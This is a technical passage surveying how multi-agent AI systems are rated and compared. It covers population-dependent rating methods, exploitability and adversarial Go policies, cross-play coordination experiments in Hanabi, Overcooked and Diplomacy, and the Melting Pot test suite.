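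Ignoring copies isn't always right, either. If a developer enters five nearly identical versions of one program, counting them five times would be a mistake. But if 80% of the counterparts an agent will meet in use are copies of one popular model, the rating should count them, because they affect how well the agent will do, just as rock does better when most of the population plays scissors. Nash averaging replaces the actual frequencies with equilibrium weights. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that this takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to disagree with the weights.

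Lanctot and colleagues recommend voting methods in which each task or match counts as a vote ranking the agents. Several of the voting rules are unaffected by copies of an agent. These methods leave more to the tester, who decides how much each vote counts and so still chooses the population, but explicitly.

### α-Rank and deviation ratings

Nash averaging applies only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which rules out social dilemmas. Two later methods cover any number of players and any mix of interests. One of them, *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019), bases its rating on a selection process in which strategies with higher payoffs tend to spread.

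1. Measure the agents' payoffs against one another.
2. Imagine a population of m members who all use the same agent, until one member switches at random to another.
3. Calculate the chance that the new agent takes over, given that members tend to copy whoever earns more. If the new agent earns Δ more than the old one, the chance is (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)), or 1/m if they earn the same.
4. Let such takeovers continue indefinitely. An agent's score is the share of the time that the whole population uses it.

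The number α sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. Testers raise it until the ranking stops changing. At that point, a worse agent almost never takes over, and multiplying all payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the ranking.

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to 56 snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero, taken at different points in its training. The final snapshot ranked first with a score of 0.39, but one taken 86% of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of several that had trained longer.

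Adding copies of an agent does change α-Rank's ratings. With one each of rock, paper and scissors, the population spends a third of its time on each. With two scissors players, under the takeover rule, it spends 0.4 of its time on rock and 0.2 on each of the other three agents. Paper's share falls from a third to 0.2 because two of the three agents that might replace it now beat it.

The method has a different weakness in social dilemmas. For two-player games with a single population, it compares what the old and new agents earn from each other. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a defector outscores tit for tat when the two meet, so the defector replaces it. Among always cooperate, tit for tat and always defect, always defect receives the entire score, even though tit-for-tat players earn three times as much with one another as defectors do.

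Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extend protection against copies to these wider games. Imagine a referee who draws a combination of strategies, one for each player, from a known distribution. A strategy's deviation gain is what a player would gain on average by always using that strategy instead of following the draw. If no strategy has a positive gain, the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The ratings come from a repeated calculation:

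1. Find a distribution that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
2. Give that gain, as a rating, to the strategies that cannot go any lower.
3. Hold those ratings fixed and repeat for the remaining strategies.

The ratings are never above 0, and higher is better. Adding copies of an agent doesn't change them, and neither does adding a mixture, such as an agent that plays rock half the time and paper the other half. Marris and colleagues tested this on a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose heavily if they make the same choice. Plain averages ranked rock first when the population was balanced and scissors first when most agents played close to paper. The deviation ratings were tied in both cases. But when the researchers left out agents that mostly play scissors, the cycle disappeared and the ratings changed.

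The next table shows all the methods applied to ordinary rock-paper-scissors with 90% win rates. Two of them give the same ratings after the extra copy is added, but none does after scissors is removed.

| Method | One of each | Second scissors added | Scissors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Tied | Rock above paper | Paper above rock |
| Elo | Tied | Rock above paper | Paper above rock |
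| Nash averaging | Tied | Tied | Paper above rock |
| α-Rank | Tied | Rock above paper | Paper above rock |
| Deviation ratings | Tied | Tied | Paper above rock |

Deviation ratings also don't change if a player receives an extra amount that depends only on what the others do, and this matters for cooperation. Suppose that, in a single round, cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives its counterpart b points. For the counterpart, the b points are such an extra amount, because they depend only on the agent's choice. Defecting therefore rates 0 and cooperating −1 whether b is 0, 2 or 200. In a repeated game the ratings do reflect cooperation that counterparts repay, which helps explain their appeal for tests such as *CoopEval*, but they still measure an agent's own success rather than the good it does to others.

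### Choosing the counterparts by definition

Another approach defines the counterparts mathematically instead of using the list of entrants. Exploitability, for instance, is how much an agent loses to the best possible opponent. An agent that always plays rock loses every match to one that always plays paper, so it has the maximum exploitability. An agent that picks at random among rock, paper and scissors has none, because no opponent can beat it on average.

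Exploitability does not depend on which agents entered, because it scores each agent against the most damaging opponent possible, which the agent may never meet. It is also a poor guide to results against other opponents. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the random player only breaks even, while one that always plays paper wins every time. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, scoring against the worst counterpart puts always defect ahead of tit for tat, because that counterpart is a defector for both.

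Omidshafiei and colleagues note that nobody can calculate the best possible opponent in large games. Testers can instead train an opponent to beat the agent and measure how often it succeeds. The result is only a lower limit on how often the agent can be beaten, because a better opponent might win more often. It also depends on how, and for how long, the testers trained the opponent.

An agent can have a high rating and still be very exploitable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. These opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out. Ratings based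 on games against ordinary strong players could not have revealed this weakness.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions based on the attack to its training. These made up 0.08% of its practice games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new opponents that still beat the retrained program. One of them exploited a different weakness and won 91% of its games against the strongest version from the end of 2023, although it won less often when KataGo searched more deeply before each move.

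Averaging over a whole class of counterparts avoids focusing on the worst one. *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Molnar, Hammond and Fu, 2023) does this for counterparts that respond only to the other player's last move. Such a counterpart has one probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates and another after the other player defects (its opening move hardly matters in the long run). A strategy's reactive mean is its average result when both probabilities are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Molnar and colleagues use it to measure how often a strategy cooperates, how rarely it is first to break off cooperation, and how closely it responds in kind. They present these measures as levels of morality that do not change with the population of opponents.

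That is true only because the definition specifies the population. A reactive mean is an ordinary average score with the weights fixed in advance. Tit for tat has a mean cooperation rate of 50%, but the rate rises to about 76% if the average covers only counterparts that cooperate more than half the time after either move. Both figures are correct, and the game gives no reason to prefer either.

The choice also affects the study's main finding that strategies with higher scores tend to do worse on all of the moral measures. A counterpart in this class is as likely to reward defection as cooperation, so on average cooperating brings nothing in return. Nice programs did well in Axelrod's first tournament because many of the entrants rewarded cooperation.

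Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, make no claim to independence. They aim for a test that could apply to any human, animal or machine, and they define social intelligence as expected performance among other agents. They call it a relative property, because the tester has to specify who the others are. Their definition contains three sets of weights:

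score(π) = Σ w_M(μ) Σ w_S(i, μ) Σ w_L(l) × R(π, i, μ, l).

Here w_M(μ) is the weight of environment μ, w_S(i, μ) is the weight of slot i in that environment, and w_L(l) is the weight of line-up l, the agents in the other slots. R is the average reward of agent π in that slot with that line-up. In a football test, the environments might be different pitches, the slots might be different positions, and the line-up would be the agent's teammates and opponents. Strong teammates make the test easier, and strong opponents make it harder.

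Choosing the line-ups is difficult because a good test needs socially intelligent counterparts, and finding them already requires a test. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe an earlier proposal that starts with one distribution of agents and repeatedly gives more weight to those that perform well. This resembles selection by payoff, so different starting distributions could lead to different tests. They also simplify the weighting by giving each agent its own weight and multiplying these to get the weight of a line-up. This treats the slots as filled independently, so it cannot represent counterparts that tend to appear together, such as copies of the same program. Still, two testers who disagree about an agent's score can compare their weights to find out why.

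### Evidence that many games are mostly transitive

The choice of opponents would matter less if strong agents rarely formed cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) present evidence in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that this is true of many competitive games. They compare a game's strategies to a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles of play beat one another in cycles, and narrow near its upper end, where skill decides most matches.

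To look for this shape, they generated about 1,000 agents for most of the games they studied, using standard search methods of varying strength. Some of the agents tried to lose. They then played the agents against one another and sorted them into layers. The agents in the equilibrium mixture form the top layer, the equilibrium of the remaining agents forms the next, and so on. A large layer means a lot of cycling. All nine real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and a tiny version of Go, had small layers at the top and bottom and larger ones between. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 records of people playing xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

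Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. This is compatible with the spinning top because the proof uses weak strategies that no sensible player would choose. Each strategy's early moves encode which one it is, and the one assigned to lose the matchup then plays to lose. Among strong players of such games, a single rating may therefore summarize skill fairly, and a change of opponents will usually leave most of the ranking intact. The attacks on KataGo are an important exception. A sample of agents built with ordinary search methods is unlikely to include an opponent trained to exploit one particular program.

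This evidence applies much less to cooperation. The study covers only two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so each match has a winner and it makes sense to ask who is stronger. In a social dilemma, an agent can do well overall without outscoring its opponent in any match, as tit for tat did in Axelrod's tournaments.

The games in the study are also ones that people choose to play. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that such games need to give players a sense of progress, so that practice brings wins over less experienced players. Some games that theorists invented for other purposes did not fit the pattern. In Blotto, where players divide their forces among several battlefields, the layers kept growing as play got stronger. Traffic, bargaining and shared fisheries were not selected as enjoyable tests of skill, so there is little reason to expect them to have the same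 shape.

Greater skill also does not resolve differences in convention. In the lever game, two agents that have settled on different levers are equally good, and further self-play training gives neither an incentive to switch.

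## Experiments pairing trained agents with strangers

Players make only one choice in the lever game, so its conventions are easy to spot. In more complex games, agents that train only with themselves can develop codes of signals that no other agent can interpret. To test how much an agent depends on such codes, researchers give it partners it did not train with.

### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. Each card is worth a point, so the maximum score is 25, and the game ends early if the players make three misplays. A player can use a turn to hint which of a partner's cards have a certain colour or number.

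Hints can also carry meanings that are not in the rules. Hu and colleagues describe two agents from separate runs of the same self-play method. One agent gave a hint about a colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other took it to mean "play your second card". Nothing about the colour favours either meaning, but both players learn together in self-play, so training rewards any code they share. The code helps an agent play with its copies but causes blunders with partners that learned a different one.

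Their remedy, Other-Play, trains each agent on its own random relabelling of the game's colours. One agent's blue may be the other's red, so a code that relies on particular colours stops working. If J is the team's expected score for a pair of policies π₁ and π₂, self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged.

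In a variant of the lever game, nine of the ten levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9, provided both players choose the same lever. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so they score 1 with a copy but only about 0.11 on average with an agent from another training run. Other-Play agents treat the nine as interchangeable and choose the tenth, which earns 0.9 with either partner. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on whether agents are tested with copies or strangers.

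For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues trained agents using SAD, a leading self-play method at the time, with and without Other-Play, and with and without an extra task of predicting which cards are safe to play or discard. For each of the four combinations they trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three random seeds each, and every pairing played 10,000 games. The self-play score averages the 12 pairings of an agent with itself, and the cross-play score averages the other 132, counting each order of play separately.

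| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The four methods score nearly the same in self-play but differ by almost 20 points in cross-play. The last column shows how much a cross-play score can depend on one member of the pool. Dropping the worst of the twelve agents raises the third method's score by 3.4 points and the fourth's by only 0.4.

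Hu and colleagues also had 20 people from a board-game club each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, not far below the Other-Play agents' 22.07. But with people it averaged 9.15, while the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75. The cross-play scores predicted which agent would do better with people, but not by how much.

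The ranking can change again with another method or more players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) presents a method whose basic version uses no conventions. In three-player Hanabi, Other-Play scored higher than this method in self-play (23.98 to 20.52) but lower in cross-play (17.36 to 20.41). Other-Play also scored lower when paired with a bot that imitates human players, but the gap was smaller (12.18 to 13.10).

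### Teammates without an agreement

Hu and colleagues prove that Other-Play is the best method for two designers to agree on, so an agent trained with it is meant for partners that were also trained to work with strangers. In ad hoc teamwork, the designers have no such agreement, and the teammates might be old programs that nobody can change.

Stone and colleagues proposed a measure that compares two candidates over a stated domain of tasks and pool of teammates. Both candidates may know the domain and the pool in advance, so the only unknown is which teammates they will get. If the pool is infinite, the testers describe it by its limits, such as a top speed of two metres per second. Stone and colleagues treat the breadth of the tasks and teammates as a way to set the test's difficulty.

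*RecBayes* (2025) still follows the earlier procedure of replacing a random team member with the agent under test. A common alternative is to take a plain average of scores over the test teammates, as *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, does. A type of teammate then counts for more if the testers happen to include more examples of it.

### Overcooked with copies, imitations and people

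Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a test from the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and deliver it. The team earns 20 points per soup. The game has five kitchens that require different kinds of coordination. In one, the cooks walk around a ring and block each other unless they go the same way. In another, a counter divides the room, and one cook has to pass ingredients and dishes across to the other.

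The researchers trained some agents in self-play, some in populations of three, and some with a model that imitates people. They built this model from half of their roughly 16 recorded games per kitchen, and used the other half to build a second model, the human proxy, as a test partner.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with the partners they had trained with, but with the human proxy they struggled even to match an agent that imitated people. Some of this drop was unavoidable because the proxy is a weaker player, but not all of it, since an agent trained with the proxy itself did far better. The agents trained with the human model came closer to that agent's score.

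In a further test, 60 people each played with one of the three kinds of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. In the main comparison, only those other two agents have scores with copies of themselves, so the results do not establish a full reversal of the ranking. They do show that an agent can score very well with copies of itself and still be a poor partner for people.

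The recorded games suggest why. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only one, and it would stand waiting for its human partner to serve soup from that pot while the person filled the other. In the ring, it moved as if its partner would always go in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. People also learned the agents' habits and worked around them, but the proxy could not. Carroll and colleagues think this adaptation is why the agents differed less when paired with people than with the proxy.

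Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to train good partners for people without first recording human games. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, and save each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. The separate runs supply different conventions, and the three snapshots supply different levels of skill.
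2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to do as well as possible with them. Because the partners cannot change, the new agent has to adapt to them.

The experiment paired the new agent with three groups of partners it had not met: a human proxy, 60 self-play agents of varied design and skill, and five untrained agents. It also tested versions of the new agent that had trained only with fully trained partners. The table gives the average number of soups per game.

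| Test partners | Fictitious Co-Play | Only fully trained partners | Only fully trained partners, with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Training with weak partners more than doubled the agent's score when paired with the human proxy. Strouse and colleagues noticed that people stand still for much of a game, which partners rarely do in self-play training.

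Next, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with the agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained in self-play, in a population or with a human model. The Fictitious Co-Play agent had also come first with all three groups of artificial partners, so the same agent ranked first with every type of partner tested.

The ranking below first place was less consistent across studies. In Carroll and colleagues' user study, the agent trained with a human model clearly beat the population-trained agent, but Strouse and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in soups delivered. The change in human partners may not be the cause, because the studies also used different learning algorithms and the later one had a population of 32 instead of three.

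### Diplomacy and the majority's conventions

Overcooked players share every reward, whereas the seven players in the board game Diplomacy compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe but need temporary allies to make progress. One player's army can support another's attack, but the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. Researchers usually study the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and have to coordinate through their moves.

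Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play, without any human games. They first tested it in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Over 26 games against top human players, it averaged 87% of the available score, or 78% after a correction for luck. It was superhuman at this version, but opponents the researchers trained to exploit it won about 86% to 90% of their games against it.

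Self-play suits two-player competitive games because neither side needs the other's help. Carroll and colleagues contrast competition with cooperation in two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that prepares for its opponent's best move expects 3 points and may get 7 if the opponent blunders. In the game with shared payoffs, an agent that counts on its partner's best move expects 8 points but may get only 1.

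Bakhtin and colleagues seated one copy of an agent with six copies of another in the seven-player game. Each player's score is the square of its number of supply centres, divided by the sum of those squares for all players, so seven equally good players would average 14.3%. DORA's rivals had all learned from human games. DipNet imitates human moves, and SearchBot also searches one turn ahead. A third agent started with networks trained on human games, then improved through self-play.

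| Lone agent | With six DipNets | With six SearchBots | With six human-initialised agents | With six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Human-initialised agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | – | 3.2% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 2.2% | – |

A lone SearchBot scored 1.1% among six DORAs, so the DORAs averaged 16.5% each. A lone DORA scored 11.0% among six SearchBots, so the SearchBots averaged 14.8% each. In both cases, the agent with six of the seven seats scored higher per seat. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that a lone DORA does no better than average among agents trained on human data. That is true among SearchBots and the human-initialised agents, but DORA scored 22.8% among DipNets, which is well above average.

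Differences between human and machine play do not fully explain these results. When the researchers trained DORA again with a different random seed, a single copy from one run playing with six from the other scored only 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run had the majority. Both runs used the same training method and no human data, but they had apparently settled on different conventions.

In 2022, a larger team tested DORA and some newer agents with people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe an agent called Diplodocus, which learns through self-play but pays a penalty for departing from human habits. In planning, each player maximises

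expected score − λ × D(π, τ),

where τ is a policy that imitates people and D measures how far the player's policy π departs from it. A large λ keeps a player close to human play, and a small one lets it concentrate on winning. Diplodocus trains with players whose λ varies and then uses a small λ itself, so it prepares for human-like partners without copying their mistakes.

In the tournament, 62 people played 200 games, each with one bot and six people. They knew that one player was a bot but not which one. The researchers also measured each agent's score in games among players drawn at random from a population of bots. BRBot, in the table below, had trained to do as well as possible against an imitation of human players.

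| Agent | With six people | In a mixed population of bots |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% | 18% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

DORA ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games, while the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 study that the tournament does not prove Diplodocus is better than the best humans or than BRBot, because the standard errors in games with people are 3 to 4 percentage points. In games among bots, the standard error is about 1 point, and BRBot is clearly behind Diplodocus.

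DORA's ranking relative to SearchBot also changed. A lone DORA had done worse than the SearchBots in the other six seats, but in the mixed population a retrained DORA scored 13% and SearchBot 7%.

### Newer tests of coordination

Researchers have since become more careful to separate kinds of partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes cross-play between runs of one method from cross-play between different methods. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports both, along with self-play and tests with human proxies and real people. Reporting both kinds of cross-play makes it easier to notice when a method works only with agents trained by the same method.

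Cross-play is usually tested between training runs of one version of a method, but real developers would write their own versions, with many small differences in the code. To test whether such differences matter, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, created 22 versions of Other-Play for a cooperative game called Yokai, with eight training runs of each. They discarded 11 versions that did poorly in self-play, so every remaining partner was a competent Other-Play agent. Partners from the same version averaged 4.89 points and partners from different versions averaged 4.85, a negligible difference. This result supports using runs of one version to stand in for separately written versions of Other-Play in Yokai, but it does not extend to partners trained in other ways.

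Tests of human compatibility now use much more data in Hanabi. *JaxAHT* describes the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (2025), whose human proxies learned from roughly 100,000 human games. Developers can access the proxies only through an evaluation service, which makes it harder to train an agent on them. The proxies are still imitations, and Carroll and colleagues' results show that people may adapt in ways that an imitation does not.

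Other work varies the setting as well as the partner. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might learn more general ways to coordinate. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) takes this approach with many Overcooked layouts. Choosing practice layouts by the agent's score, instead of by how far it fell short of the best possible score, improved the agent's results with a human proxy in all five test kitchens. A 2026 benchmark uses OvercookedV2, a revision of the game, to test how well agents adapt to unfamiliar teammates and layouts at the same time.

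*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports a study with 119 human participants in which an adaptive agent earned significantly higher team scores than two alternatives.

The broadest comparison comes from *JaxAHT*, which supplies test teammates for Overcooked, Hanabi and a food-gathering game. Some follow hand-written rules, some come from training algorithms, and some learned from human play. No training method was best on every task. Fictitious Co-Play was among the three strongest overall, even though some competing methods were designed to produce more varied partners.

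The library divides an agent's score with each teammate by the best known score with that teammate. Otherwise, a low score might only mean that the teammate is weak. This adjustment can change how agents rank. Suppose the best known scores with two teammates are 10 and 100. Agent X scores 8 and 50 with them, and agent Y scores 4 and 60. Y has the higher plain average, 32 to 29, but X has the higher adjusted average, 0.65 to 0.5. The best known scores are estimates of the best possible ones, and the researchers had to raise them when some agents in the benchmark exceeded them.

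### Who counts as "most strangers"

These improvements support a serious objection to the claim that scores always depend on the partners. An agent trained with sufficiently diverse partners may do well with most strangers, in which case the exact mix in the test will matter little.

Strouse and colleagues' results are good evidence for this. Fictitious Co-Play beat its three rivals with each of the three test groups in every kitchen, so it would stay first if the groups appeared in different proportions, as long as the mix within each group stayed the same. It also came first with human partners, whose play the researchers had not tailored to the method.

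How widely these results apply depends on how the researchers chose the strangers. Strouse and colleagues recruited US residents from an online research platform, each with an approval rate of at least 95% in earlier studies, and paid them 10 cents per soup, so they had good reason to cooperate. Carroll and colleagues removed incomplete games and those of the many participants who seemed more interested in testing the agent's limits, for example by getting in its way. With all games included, the human-model agent's advantage over the self-play agent was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06). The 2025 study of 119 people also excluded data from inactive participants. Such exclusions are reasonable for measuring cooperation with people who are trying, but an agent in public use will also meet people who aren't.

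Artificial test partners are an even more selective sample. Strouse and colleagues tested with varied self-play agents and untrained agents, which were new individuals of the same kinds as the training partners. In *JaxAHT*, a method called CoMeDi generated some of the test teammates and was also one of the three strongest training methods. The test did not reuse the training partners, but it may still favour methods whose training partners resemble the test teammates.

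Adding more partners of the same kind does not solve this. Strouse and colleagues found that increasing the number of separately trained partners from 4 to 32 raised the score with the human proxy from 8.4 to 10.6 soups. With 128 partners it was 10.8, which is within the variation between training runs. Beyond 32, more self-play partners therefore add little for this proxy, but this result is not evidence about types of partner that self-play never produces.

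The objection is also weaker when interests conflict. Every partner in Overcooked gains from a delivered soup, so an agent loses little by following its partner's lead. In a social dilemma, an agent also learns from its training partners whether cooperating increases its reward. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent choosing between tit for tat and always defecting will learn to defect if it trains with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators and defectors. It will learn tit for tat if tit-for-tat players replace the cooperators. Both training populations contain two types of partner in equal numbers, so diversity alone does not determine which policy the agent learns.

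## Test suites with fixed background populations

Developers who choose both the training partners and the test partners can choose unfamiliar test partners that suit their agent. A fair comparison requires testing every agent under the same conditions, with partners that none of the agents has trained with. Melting Pot, which Leibo and colleagues released in 2021, provides such partners ready-made. The researchers trained most of them with reinforcement learning, which takes much less work than programming a new game for each test.

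### How Melting Pot builds a test

Every test in the suite has two parts:

substrate + background population = scenario.

The substrate is the physical environment, including the map, the objects and the rules for how things move. The background population is the set of agents already in it. Developers can train their own agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but those agents never meet the background population before the test, and their networks do not change during it. A scenario therefore tests how well agents handle unfamiliar counterparts in an environment they already know.

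The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, for 2 to 16 players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles.

In a scenario with m seats for the agents under test, the testers fill each of those seats with a random draw from the focal population and the remaining seats with background agents. The main score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average reward of the focal players alone:

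focal return = (1/m) × Σ E[R_i], summed over the m focal seats,

where E[R_i] is the expected total reward of the player in seat i. Suppose three focal players earn 30, 20 and 10 points, and four background players earn 5 each. The focal return is 20, although the average for the whole group is only 11.4.

Because the draws are independent, developers cannot assign one agent to each job. A team of a specialist cleaner and a specialist harvester may end up with two harvesters. Leibo and colleagues intended this because they wanted to reward generalists.

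The number of focal seats determines the kind of test. In resident mode, focal players outnumber background players, and the scenario usually tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, focal players are the minority and often have to follow the background players' conventions. In one visitor scenario, berries ripen faster when most of the bushes are the same colour. Four focal players who prefer red berries join twelve background players who plant green ones, and the four do best by accepting green.

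Universalization mode has no background players. The testers draw one focal agent and fill every player slot with copies of it, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. In a game about running chemical reactions, a method called OPRE did well in training and in the other scenarios but poorly in this mode. Some of its agents had learned specialised jobs that depended on others doing the rest.

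Leibo and colleagues built the background agents in three steps:

1. **Specification.** A designer decides how the agent should behave and chooses rewards that will teach it to do so. For more complicated behaviour, the designer trains several simple skills and links them with a short program. One agent, for example, cleans a river only while others are cleaning it.
2. **Training.** The agent trains with a mixture of others. Some of them pursue the game's ordinary rewards, because they are likely to resemble the agents that will later take the test.
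3. **Quality control.** The designer watches the agent in 10 to 30 episodes with other background agents and rejects it if it does not behave as specified.

The last step confirms that a background agent does what its designer wanted, but it gives no evidence of how common such agents are elsewhere.

### Different partners reward different behaviour

The scenario descriptions in the 2022 version include the designers' view of how to score well. The best behaviour in the same game can reverse when the partners change.

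In Coins, two players each have a colour. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. In Clean Up, seven players eat apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. In Boat Race, pairs of players cross a river by paddling, which is fast if both do it, or by flailing, which is slow but does not depend on the partner.

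| Game | Background players | Best behaviour for focal players |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | One who takes only coins of its own colour, whatever happens | Take every coin |
| Coins | One who retaliates after losing three coins within 150 steps | Take only coins of their own colour |
| Clean Up | Four who keep cleaning, whatever the visitors do | Eat and never clean |
| Clean Up | Three who never clean | Clean together |
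| Boat Race | Five who always paddle | Paddle |
| Boat Race | Five who always flail | Flail |

The suite is meant to reward agents that recognise their partners and adjust, and such an agent could do well in every scenario. For an agent with fixed habits, the average score depends on how many scenarios of each kind the designers wrote. Of the seven Coins scenarios, four reward cooperation and three reward defection. If the designers added two more scenarios with unconditional cooperators, five of the nine would reward defection, even though the rules of the game would be the same.

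### Early results

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. They trained an ordinary version of each, which pursued its own reward, and a prosocial version, which pursued the group's average reward.

In two of the coordination games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the prosocial versions of A3C and OPRE did about as well in self-play as the ordinary ones. With unfamiliar partners, their scores fell closer to those of an agent that moved at random. Leibo and colleagues argue that the prosocial agents had trained only with other cooperators and learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

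The result was the opposite in Clean Up, where only the prosocial versions did significantly better than random. An agent rewarded only for its own apples has little reason to leave the orchard and learn to clean. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the self-interested ones, but neither kind of training was better everywhere.

The 2022 results agreed with the earlier ones on Clean Up but not on Stag Hunt, where prosocial agents were now among the best. The algorithms' ranking also changed. In 2021, V-MPO came first, followed by OPRE and A3C. In 2022, an improved A3C under a new name came first and OPRE came last. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is a component they added to help A3C learn from rewards of very different sizes. They also suggest that the new scenarios may have been harder for OPRE. Because the agents and the scenarios changed at the same time, these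 explanations cannot be separated using the published averages.

### The scale depends on the other agents tested

Rewards in one game may run into the hundreds and in another stay below ten, so Leibo and colleagues rescaled the scores before averaging them. In each scenario, the worst agent tested got 0 and the best got 1:

rescaled score = (return − worst return) / (best return − worst return).

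The agents that set this scale included one that acted at random and "exploiters" trained directly on the test scenario. An agent's score therefore depends on its partners and on which other agents the researchers tested, even those it never met.

This can change a ranking. For example, suppose a comparison starts with agents A and B and a random agent that scores 0 in two scenarios. Agent C then joins.

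| Agent | Return in scenario 1 | Return in scenario 2 | Rescaled average without C | Rescaled average with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| C | 40 | 60 | – | 1.00 |

B ranks above A until C is added to the comparison. C's high return in the second scenario makes B's advantage over A there look small, so A then ranks above B, even though neither has played another game.

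The ends of the scale can also mislead. In Coins, the random agent's score was so far below zero that every trained agent seemed to do well. If random play earns −90 and the best agent earns 10, an agent that earns nothing gets a rescaled score of 0.9. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate. In one set of cooking scenarios, the random agent beat all the others because it kept out of the way of competent partners, while the trained agents interfered with them.

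### Effects on the background players

The focal return leaves out the background players' rewards. When an agent takes its partner's coin in Coins, it gains 1 point and the partner loses 2, but only the gain counts towards the agent's score. Leibo and colleagues therefore proposed secondary measures, including the background players' average return and how equally rewards are distributed among them. If the background players stand in for people, these measures give some indication of how the tested agents might affect others.

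The prosocial agents did better on this measure. Background players earned more on average with them than with the ordinary versions, even though the prosocial agents themselves earned less. In Chicken, a game in which the worst outcome comes when both players defect, the prosocial agents greatly raised the background players' average return but made returns among those players slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues suggest that returns were less equal because only some background players found a prosocial agent to take advantage of.

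A background return can be high because the focal agent cooperates well or because it is easy to exploit. Evaluations need to report the focal and background returns together, since either can improve at the other's expense.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 contest in which 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 hidden scenarios in four games. The organisers ranked teams by focal return, using a scale based on the best and worst of the previously published agents. Eight teams beat the best of those agents.

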